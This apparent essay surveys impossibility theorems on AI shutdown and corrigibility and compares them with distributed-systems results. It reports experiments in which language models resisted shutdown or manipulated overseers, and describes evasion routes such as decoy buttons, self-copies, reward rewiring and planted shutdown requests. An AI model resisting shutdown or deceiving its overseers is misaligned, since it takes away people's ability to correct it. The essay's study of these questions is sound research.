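| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't mind moving probability between options it is indifferent between | 1 |
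| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between futures with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |
| Patience | It accepts some losses now for larger gains later, and refuses some gains now that cost more later | 3 |

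According to the First Theorem, an agent in a shutdown-influencing state reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and Cause if it prefers the future in which it shuts down. The proof treats all three actions as lotteries over the same two futures. The agent doesn't care which action led to a future, so it compares only the probabilities, and Better Chances then determines its choice. The fact-finding agent prefers ten facts to four, so it chooses Prevent. If an agent has no preference between the two futures, the theorem doesn't imply that it will interfere.

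By definition, nothing the agent does in this state makes its later work better or worse, so an agent that chooses Prevent reduces its overseers' control without serving them better. This rules out the objection that a good agent should make shutdown less likely because people seldom turn off a machine that serves them well.

The Second Theorem suggests that exact indifference about shutdown is rare. Suppose there are six short futures, in which the agent shuts down early after finding 0 to 5 facts, and six long futures with the same numbers of facts. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer among futures of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short future with 3 facts and a long one with 2, it must therefore prefer a short future with 4 facts to that long one. So each long future can tie with at most one short future. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties,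 and in the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference it might act on.

The result depends mainly on completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither and may still prefer neither when one improves slightly. For example, a person may be unable to choose between two careers, and an extra dollar of salary in one may not settle the matter. If an agent's preferences are complete, it lacks a preference only when two options are tied, and the smallest improvement to either breaks the tie. In the test, an agent that was indifferent between 4 facts with shutdown and 10 without it would therefore choose Prevent as soon as it expected an eleventh.

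### What a patient agent will pay

In real situations, interfering with the button takes time and energy that an agent could spend on its goal. Thornley wrote the Third Theorem partly to answer the hope that this cost would keep agents from interfering. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a future with utility i at one step and j at the next, and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ for one in which the agent shuts down after the first step. Suppose a patient agent prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. In other words, it will give up e now to gain ke later, and will not take an extra e now if it costs le later. Then at least one of the following holds:

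- It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it would give up e now to avoid shutdown.
- It prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would give up e now to bring shutdown about.

By Completeness, the agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, prefers the reverse, or is indifferent. Transitivity then implies the first result, the second, or both. The full theorem also allows other steps before, between and after these two.

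For example, a useful fact-finding agent should prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Suppose it doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or runs for another step without finding anything. It would then rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down, so it would give up all 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

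The theorem doesn't show that the agent can protect itself from shutdown by making that sacrifice. Thornley accepts that impatient agents might be safe if interference always required a greater sacrifice than they would make, but notes that this becomes harder to guarantee as agents become more patient.

Another objection is that developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley replies that they couldn't be confident the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button might still mislead that person, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that don't respond to the button. It might also interfere despite its dislike if it found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. The Third Theorem makes both dangers more serious,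 since a patient agent may be willing to sacrifice a good deal to find a new method.

All three theorems are conditional claims about agents with certain preferences. FLP is conditional too, but its premises describe the task and the network, and the result holds for every deterministic program a designer could write under them. Most of Thornley's premises describe the agent itself, so the theorems don't rule out a program that is both useful and shutdownable. The claim that useful agents tend to meet the premises is a separate argument, supported by examples such as the fact-finder, and it is harder to assess than the proofs.

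### Nayebi's reward maximizer

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result that looks more like FLP. It concerns an agent that receives a numerical reward at every step and can observe only part of its environment, so it has to act on its beliefs about the rest. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is between 0 and 1. Proposition 1 has these premises:

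1. The agent maximizes the expected sum of a single stream of rewards, discounted in this way.
2. It can take an action called OFF, after which it receives 0 forever.
3. It can take an action called REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
4. Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

The proposition states that no reward function makes such an agent meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of this kind. For example, suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1, the constant is 3, and γ is 0.9. OFF is worth 0, honest work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and rewritten rewards are worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The agent therefore chooses REWIRE and abandons its task. Afterwards, it would lose 30 by shutting down.

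The conclusion depends mostly on the REWIRE premise, which gives the agent an action better than all others and assumes that the agent values a rewritten reward as much as a real one. An agent that cared about the facts themselves would gain nothing by changing the counter that records them. The proof also includes a step, not needed for the conclusion, in which the agent passes through a catastrophic state to reach a reward half as large as the constant. This step contradicts the premise that the constant is more than twice the largest ordinary reward, and an agent with REWIRE available would prefer REWIRE anyway.

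The proposition is only partly about shutdown, because OFF is an action the agent takes itself and nobody in the model presses a button. An agent that doesn't switch itself off unprompted isn't resisting anyone, and the 2015 requirements forbid it to seek shutdown. The test from the beginning of this section requires adding a human with a button to the model. If shutdown is then worth 0 and continuing is worth more, the agent chooses Prevent, as the First Theorem also predicts.

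Nayebi reads the proposition as ruling out a single reward, and proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority. Under its premises, the proposition covers every reward function, much as FLP covers every deterministic protocol. But FLP holds even under favorable conditions, with a network that loses no messages and at most one crash, whereas Nayebi's proposition assumes that the agent has an overwhelming incentive to misbehave.

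The same paper also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, someone could build an agent that does something catastrophic if that program ever finishes and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The theorem limits what inspectors can verify about arbitrary agents, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a corrigible one. Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible if inspectors consider only a limited number of steps.

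### Theorems as a guide to solutions

Thornley presents his theorems as a guide for designers. He argues that we can't be more confident that an agent won't manipulate the shutdown button than we are that it violates at least one premise. This is slightly too strong, since an agent that met every premise could still happen to be indifferent about manipulating the button in the one case that arose. But nobody could rely on that indifference, because a single extra fact would end it.

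For each premise, he therefore asked whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. An agent that violates Backward Induction, for example, wouldn't think even one step ahead, so it could hardly be useful. An agent that violates Transitivity might be useful, but it's hard to see how the violation would make it safer. Thornley found no premise for which both answers were clearly yes, but he thought Completeness was worth a closer look and was already working on agents that violate it.

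In an online discussion of the theorems, a critic objected that the second was well known and that the third added little to common sense. Thornley replied that he first got the idea that incomplete preferences might help from thinking about these two theorems.

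## Which premises of the shutdown theorems can be given up

### Complete preferences

Two of Thornley's three theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that they have no gaps. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents whose preferences have gaps. These agents satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent can prefer getting ten facts by tomorrow to getting nine facts by tomorrow, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

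The fact-finding agent would then choose at random between finding 4 facts with shutdown tonight and finding 10 without it, and would still do so if the 10 became 11. This blocks the Second Theorem, which relies on an extra fact to break the tie.

Real agents seldom choose between certain trajectories. They choose between actions that make shutdown more or less likely. Thornley first covered such choices with a rule called Timestep Dominance: the agent rejects an action if another is at least as good whenever shutdown comes, and better for at least one time of shutdown. His 2025 paper derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from POST and some further assumptions. For each possible length l, take the expected utility u of an action if the agent shuts down at l. The agent chooses X over Y if

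Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

as long as both actions leave the same lengths possible. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent acts as if it could not change them.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would find nine facts instead of ten if it kept running after preventing the press. Leave scores 4 + 10 = 14 and Prevent scores 4 + 9 = 13, so the agent leaves the button alone, although Prevent still has the higher expected number of facts. The agent can still invest in better methods. A new search method might yield 3 facts instead of 4 if the agent shuts down tonight, but 14 instead of 10 if it keeps running. Timestep Dominance doesn't settle this choice, but under Neutrality+ the agent adopts the method because it scores 3 + 14 = 17, compared with 14 for the old one.

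If the agent could prevent shutdown without giving anything up, Leave and Prevent would tie, and it might choose either. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore assume that resisting shutdown always requires giving something up. They also assume that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. An agent that did would be like a person who chooses to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. Thornley and colleagues consider this argument plausible but still somewhat speculative.

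The 2023 impossibility proof about bets implies that such an agent must sometimes bet badly. If shutdown is 90% likely in the earlier example, betting on running scores 1 + 0 = 1 and betting on shutdown scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. Under Neutrality+, the agent therefore bets on running, and its expected payoff is 0.1 instead of 0.8. Giving shutdown more weight would correct this choice but make the agent bet badly when shutdown is unlikely. Such an agent might not write handover notes even when it is almost certain to be shut down.

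Gaps in preferences can also make an agent easy to exploit. It might swap a long trajectory with 10 facts for a short one with 4, and then swap that for a long one with 9. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* derives conditions under which an agent avoids sequences of choices that foreseeably leave it worse off.

### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

Ordinary training rewards results, so an agent learns to prefer whichever length brings more reward. Thornley and colleagues use a different reward function, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same game many times, and in game i it receives

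λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for a coin of value c. Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a game of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, after two long games a third long one counts for 0.9 of its value and a short one for 1.11. The agent can't remember earlier games, so it can't alternate deliberately. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within it.

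They tested this on a small grid where the game ended after four moves, unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The extra moves let it reach a coin worth 3 instead of one worth 2. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 games each. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.995 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.199 for the ordinary agents. The DReST agents collected 90% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, and the ordinary agents collected 94%.

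Outside a grid, developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time. Thornley and colleagues therefore left m out of the reward and varied the value of one coin. The randomness score stayed above 0.5 while that coin was worth between one tenth and ten times as much as the other. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the same episode length nearly nine times in ten. Thornley and colleagues reply that even a biased choice shows a lack of preference, and that accepting a loss to bias it further would still make no sense.

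These agents were trained and tested on the same grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with unfamiliar designs. The DReST agents, each trained with one of two algorithms, scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness. They collected about three-quarters of the coins available for their chosen length, 11% and 18% more than ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

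### Tests on language models

A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of 2,048 training prompts offered four options: a good and a bad short trajectory, and a good and a bad long one. On new tasks, both trained models chose the two good options almost equally often.

A second test gave the models a kind of choice they had not seen in training. They could make early shutdown less likely, but doing so lowered the score they would get for each possible shutdown time. It still raised their expected score, because longer trajectories scored more, but a neutral agent would always refuse.

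| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The models had not simply become more random, since that would have moved the figures in the second row towards 50%. But Qwen still gave a probability of almost 30% to an option it should never take. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid that kind of option. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer to postpone shutdown 91% of the time before training and 47% after. All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they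 don't show how an agent would behave if it could actually resist shutdown.

A reader of Thornley's original proposal doubted that developers could make such preferences hold in every situation, arguing that if they could, they could do the same for honesty and solve the safety problem that way. Thornley and colleagues expect neutrality to be easier to instill than human values because it is simple and developers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts, but they have not yet tested this.

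The 2015 requirements also demand that an agent create only shutdownable agents, which POST doesn't guarantee. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes this in a reply to a reader, but points out that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too. A neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would have a better chance of stopping it.

### A single reward

Nayebi responded to his own impossibility result by scoring an agent on five values: deference to a human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task. He kept the list short because of an earlier impossibility result of his, about how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. He proved that a large set creates a burden that even perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power can't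 avoid. Nayebi concluded that developers should settle on a small set of values, though the lower bounds don't determine which ones, and he looked for a set sufficient for corrigibility.

In his one-round model, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the agent off. It scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights on the five values, in order, are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without permission changes the agent's weighted deference score from +43 to −43, a loss of 86. The agent could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it waits.

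Nayebi proves that under suitable weights, the best policy always waits for human approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits. Needing approval for every action is a serious drawback if the task takes thousands of steps. The human also has to judge the proposals well. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. To guarantee a net benefit, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutdown.

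The agent still maximizes one number, the weighted sum of the five values, so separating the values is not enough to escape Nayebi's impossibility result. That result assumes the agent has a REWIRE action for rewriting its own rewards. The new model has no such action, but if it did, a patient agent would take it for the same reason as before. The design escapes the result by giving up the REWIRE premise, which means assuming that developers can build in the values so that the agent can't overwrite them.

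The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. In an early version of the paper, the proof requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest score possible in a round, where γ is the value of a reward one step ahead relative to one now. One of those margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. The highest score is more than four times that weight, because it includes that weight and three larger ones. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, and γ below 1/9. An agent that discounts future rewards this steeply is unsuited to most work. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with every round.

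Someone could still hack the agent and change its values, so inspectors would have to keep checking it, and each check would cover only a limited number of steps. Nayebi shows that the inspectors can do this while learning only whether the agent passed, so a company wouldn't have to reveal how its model works.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines several of these departures from ordinary utility. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Nayebi gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers by limiting how much the task can be worth. Without that limit, a large enough reward would outweigh deference.

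### A known objective

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, is based on uncertainty. The agent's goal is to help a human, but it is uncertain how much its planned action would be worth to that person. This value is U, and shutdown is worth 0. If the human knows U and chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the expected value of acting at once or switching off.

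For example, suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the agent waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 6. The agent leaves the switch alone because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. Thornley's First Theorem still applies, but here a shutdown request changes which future the agent prefers.

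This incentive depends on how reliable the human is. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, so the agent prefers to act at once when q is above 0.4. For an agent that is 95% sure its action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10q, so it bypasses the human when q is above 0.05. An agent that is certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if it is wrong.

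In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues study humans who communicate their preferences with limited rationality. Nayebi cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that an agent may become less willing to wait when the human knows more, because the decision to wait itself conveys information. His own agent avoids this problem because it is rewarded for waiting regardless of what it or the human knows.

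Thornley and colleagues have a more basic objection. The agent defers only because it already has the goal of serving the human. If training has given it some other goal, the human's wish to switch it off is no evidence about how to achieve that goal. The proposal therefore seems to solve the shutdown problem only if the alignment problem is already solved.

### The preference for staying on

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses building an agent whose primary goal is to be turned off. Goldstein and Robinson had made a similar proposal.

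The developers block the agent's access to its off switch and let it earn shutdown by doing useful work. A weak agent has no better way to reach its goal of being shut down, so it works. An agent that could escape its developers' control would switch itself off, which is why Conitzer calls the goal a safety valve. Goldstein and Robinson add that such shutdowns would act as trip wires, warning developers that a system had acquired dangerous capabilities.

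One design drops the requirement that an agent not seek shutdown. It works only if the agent can switch itself off more easily than it can provoke someone else into doing so. Thornley and colleagues warn that the agent might also do serious harm while making sure nobody could ever turn it on again. If the design works as intended, the agent stops being useful as soon as it can get past the block on shutting itself down, so developers who want a more capable agent have to build a stronger block.

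### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that developers need to make such sacrifices. He doesn't dispute the proofs, but asks whether they show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

In Thornley's test, nobody has asked the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button. Thorstad adds such a request. An urgent request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now prefer shutdown, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes also won't be indifferent to whether it has defied a request, which violates one of the First Theorem's premises. Getting from the theorem to a catastrophe therefore requires assuming that agents will be badly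 mistaken about what people want or largely unconcerned with it. That assumption is much stronger than Thornley's claim that perfect alignment is difficult, because an agent can sometimes disobey without causing a catastrophe.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behavior during training. For every goal that favors shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favor staying on, so resistance becomes likely. Thorstad replies that agents learn general features of situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one before.

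The experimental evidence on whether language models resist shutdown is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But these models date from 2025, and none faced a task in which continuing would do serious harm.

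Thornley and colleagues intend POST as a second line of defense, for agents that acquire the wrong goals despite their developers' efforts. Such an agent may not care about human wishes, so Thorstad can't assume it would respect a request. His argument suggests that people are less likely to need the safeguard, but it doesn't show that the safeguard would fail.

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game or one worth 4 in a long game. An ordinary agent takes the 4, while a POST agent chooses at random and averages 3. If the long game's coin is worth 100 instead, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the POST agent averages 51. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. As a share of what the ordinary agent would collect, it stays below half when there are two equally likely lengths, but it can reach almost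 90% when there are ten.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it counts only the coins available for the length the agent chose. They chose this measure because counting all the coins would reward a preference for longer trajectories, which could lead more advanced agents to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this. Much of the loss also depends on the agent deciding how long it runs. If its overseers decide, they can allow extra time for the larger coin, but a neutral agent has no incentive to tell them the extra time would be worthwhile.

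## Whether the precedent carries over to AI agents

Researchers who give up complete preferences or a single reward are treating the shutdown theorems much as Ben-Or treated FLP. Their hope of success rests on an argument from precedent:

1. Impossibility theorems helped engineers build distributed systems.
2. They helped because their premises were explicit, because designers could relax the premises one at a time, and because the weaker guarantee was still worth having.
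3. The theorems about shutdown share these features.
4. So they can help engineers build agents that people can shut down.

History only partly supports the first step. PBFT's designers used theorems to justify both its number of replicas and its timeouts, but compare-and-swap and Bitcoin owe little to the theorems that now explain them. If AI follows the same pattern, theorems will explain and correct designs more often than they inspire them. Thornley has already taken one design idea, incomplete preferences, from his own proofs of shutdown theorems. But he is a theorist, and his team has so far tested agents with such preferences only on small grids and multiple-choice questions.

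The second step explains why theorems were useful, but not why they were influential. CAP was most influential as a slogan without its premises, and supporters of NoSQL databases used it to defend outdated answers that partitions had not caused. A slogan such as "AI cannot be controlled" could spread in the same way.

As for the third step, Thornley's premises are about as explicit as FLP's, but they are harder to check. An engineer can find out whether a server has a clock, whereas researchers can only infer from a neural network's choices whether its preferences are complete, and it may choose differently outside the tests. A designer can also relax one of FLP's premises by adding a clock or accepting a delay, but most of Thornley's premises describe the agent itself, so relaxing one means producing a different kind of agent. Researchers can tell from the theorem what kind that is, but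 not how to make it.

### Always safe, sometimes less useful

Paxos is always safe, and it makes progress when the network delivers messages promptly. The counterpart would be an AI agent that never resists shutdown and is sometimes less useful as a result.

Not resisting shutdown is a safety property in the technical sense, because a finite record can prove a breach, such as a log of the agent disabling its shutdown button. Obeying a shutdown command is a liveness property if the agent is only required to shut down eventually. An agent that always promises to stop after one more task never provably breaks that requirement, so overseers need to set a deadline.

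The table compares Paxos with the two designs from the previous section.

| | Paxos | Thornley's neutral agent | Nayebi's deferential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should always hold | No two processes decide differently | The agent gives nothing up to influence when it shuts down | The agent waits for a human's approval before acting |
| What may suffer | Decisions may be late | The agent may choose a short, unproductive run | Work stops while the agent waits |
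| When it works well | A majority is running and messages are prompt | Overseers decide how long the agent runs | The human answers quickly and judges well |
| Basis for the guarantee | A proof about the program that the processes run | A proof about ideal training results, and tests of trained agents | A proof about an ideal agent that cannot rewrite its rewards |

The resemblance is weakest in the last row. Engineers cannot control the timing of messages, and the safety of Paxos does not depend on it. AI developers cannot fully control which goals an agent acquires in training, so a comparable guarantee would have to hold whatever those goals were. Thornley aims for this, because a neutral agent with bad goals would still have no reason to give anything up to avoid being shut down. But neutrality has to come from training too, the same process that may have given the agent the wrong goals.

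### Written protocols and trained models

Lamport could prove that Paxos is safe because he had written down every step. Programmers made mistakes when they implemented it, but they could compare their software with the protocol. Developers of AI models choose the data and the rewards, and have no such protocol to compare the resulting model with. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sorting algorithm, which people trust because of a proof that it puts every possible list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

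Agarwal argues that no general procedure can provide this kind of assurance for AI alignment. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. According to Agarwal's theorem, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. Agarwal compares this result with CAP.

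The simplest example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for inputs between those two values. By another indistinguishability argument, a tester who never tries such an input must either certify both systems or reject both.

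The example, however, assumes that testers judge a system only by its answers. A tester who can look inside the system can read the threshold, and Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself. Real networks have far too many parameters to read in this way, and for them Agarwal also relies on proofs that exact verification is computationally intractable in the worst case. Those proofs rule out a single efficient method that works on every network, but developers might still be able to build a particular network that is easy to check.

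Agarwal then works out what remains when a designer gives up each property:

- Without tractability, exact solvers can check small networks.
- Without completeness, a procedure can certify behavior on a limited range of inputs. In an experiment on a network with 32 hidden units, a standard method certified a safety rule on up to 49% of the region where the rule should hold, and reached no verdict on larger parts.
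- Without soundness, developers can test a sample of inputs and estimate the risk of error. Agarwal places all current evaluations of alignment here.

All these methods are older than the theorem, so it did not lead anyone to them. It can still lead developers to state weaker claims precisely, as Lynch hoped impossibility results would. Agarwal recommends specifying, for every safety claim, which property it gives up and which inputs it covers.

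### Failures that nobody can repair

Failures in distributed systems can usually be repaired. Cloudflare's database accepted writes again after six minutes, and a bank that pays out too much can ask for the money back. Engineers learned from such failures and improved their systems. But if an agent disables its off switch, engineers lose the means of correcting it, and a sufficiently capable agent might make that loss permanent.

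A failure rate that is acceptable for a database may be too high for shutting down an AI agent. Suppose an agent obeys each shutdown request with probability 99%, independently of the others. Over a hundred requests, the chance that it disobeys at least once is 63%.

Probabilistic guarantees also depend on whether an adversary can bring about the unlucky cases. Ben-Or's protocol finishes with probability 1 because nobody can predict the coin flips. An agent with a reason to resist shutdown might search for the rare situation in which its training fails, much as Constable's attacker searches for the schedule that keeps a protocol running forever. If an agent can choose when to resist, its average behavior in tests is weak evidence of what it will do.

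This objection is less serious for agents too weak to do lasting harm. Developers can watch those agents fail and retrain them, much as engineers watched databases fail and fixed them. It is unclear whether what developers learn this way will still apply to agents that could prevent the retraining.

### Whose command, and what kind of agent

Corrigibility has no agreed specification, unlike consensus, which nearly everyone defines by the same three conditions, even if definitions of validity vary. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for shutdown alone, Goldstein and Robinson would drop one of them, and Nayebi replaced the list with five values of his own. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, say that people mostly understand the wider goal of alignment intuitively and that it needs a more rigorous definition.

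This difference may disappear as the field matures. Early papers on mutual exclusion also solved slightly different problems, and Cremers and Hibbard found their theorem harder to state than to prove. Trying to prove impossibility results might help AI researchers settle what they want.

Even the requirement that an agent "shuts down when told to" doesn't specify who may give the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding agents at work. When the models had no way to check the sender, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a request planted in a file. The less an agent can tell about a request's source, the more it has to treat genuine and planted requests alike.

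Signatures help with AI agents, as they do in the Byzantine generals problem. Every model obeyed genuine requests more often on at least one of two benchmarks when it could have a request's signature checked. But a signature establishes only who sent the request, and some models confirmed the signature and kept working.

Researchers also disagree about whether trained models are agents in the theorems' sense, with stable preferences that determine their choices. In the 2026 tests by Biyani and colleagues, current models usually stopped when told to, but none did so every time, and they refused more often for some tasks and wordings than for others. An agent with a fixed preference about shutdown should not be so sensitive to wording. But developers want agents that pursue long tasks consistently, so the theorems may describe later models better.

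### The view that control is impossible

Some researchers draw a much more discouraging lesson from impossibility theorems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that humanity cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. The survey he wrote with Mario Brcic, which lists more than forty results and conjectures from logic, economics, control theory and AI, is more cautious than his argument.

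Brcic and Yampolskiy explain that the proof of uncontrollability concerns explicit control, in which a machine carries out orders literally. The proof relies on paradoxes of self-reference, such as the order "disobey this order". They point out that the same proof would rule out control over another person, and even over oneself. This suggests that the definition of control is too demanding. They leave open whether people could control a machine that interprets orders with common sense or works out what people intend.

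The entry in their list closest to the shutdown problem is "uninterruptibility", the claim that people cannot turn off an intelligent agent under certain conditions. They mark it as unproven because researchers have found both possibility and impossibility results under different assumptions.

They conclude that nobody can prove an AI system completely safe, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Their argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which generalizes Turing's 1936 result. Like Nayebi's theorem about checking arbitrary agents, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the proof that Paxos never produces two decisions. They also argue, more convincingly, that AI systems operate in a physical world whose rules nobody fully knows. Chubby, for example, lost data even though Paxos is provably safe.

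A more sweeping argument on online AI safety forums concerns machines that maintain and replace their own parts. Such machines would need different conditions than people do, and parts that happened to change their surroundings in ways that helped them spread would become more common. A control system would have to detect and correct all these effects. Supporters say it could never keep up, so the machines would eventually make the planet uninhabitable for people. A critic replied that a well-aligned system would foresee the danger and design against it.

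This argument isn't yet a theorem, because it has no precise model from which the conclusion follows, so a designer can't identify a premise to relax. But its supporters sensibly propose that a field hoping to control advanced AI should spend some of its money on trying to prove that control is impossible. Lynch divided her efforts in much the same way.

### Learning from hard problems

Theoretical computer science also offers ways to learn from such results without giving up on the goal. The simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best way to use limited resources, puzzled theorists because it was fast in practice but could take exponentially long on the worst inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that these bad inputs are isolated, so a small random change to one typically makes it easy to solve.

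Alex Turner and colleagues found roughly the reverse for AI goals. In environments with certain symmetries, most variants of a goal reward an agent for gaining power, and harmless variants are rare. This doesn't establish how often training would produce each kind, since developers don't choose goals at random. But it suggests checking whether any proposed solution still works after small errors. Exact indifference about shutdown fails this test, while a preferential gap can pass it, which is one reason to prefer Thornley's approach.

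Another example is the question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody has answered it, but theorists have proved that three well-known kinds of argument cannot settle it by themselves. Readers of a claimed proof can therefore ask how it overcomes the limits of these arguments.

The shutdown theorems can serve the same purpose now. If a developer claims to have a useful agent that will not interfere with its shutdown button, others can ask which of Thornley's premises the agent violates. An answer such as "it is well trained" would not be enough, because it does not identify a premise. The theorems can be used this way as long as the proofs are correct, even if AI agents do not develop as databases did.

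### Trilemmas and design rules

Several papers from 2026 try to apply impossibility results to AI as engineers have applied them to distributed systems. The most convincing is *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026). It starts with a chatbot that refuses to give a user tactics for upsetting a coworker. The chatbot does list those tactics for a user who claims to expect them from a coworker, so a malicious user can get them just by changing the question.

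They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. Suppose a guard can protect one of two bank branches, and a robber attacks one. A successful robbery costs the bank 3 in London and 1 in Madrid. The guard should choose at random, protecting London with probability 3/4. If an AI publishes this plan, the robber can solve one equation to find his own best plan, which is to attack London with probability 1/4. In large games, too, deriving one side's plan from the other's is easier than finding either from scratch.

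Mattsson and colleagues prove that an AI cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- It always tells the defender enough to find the best plan.
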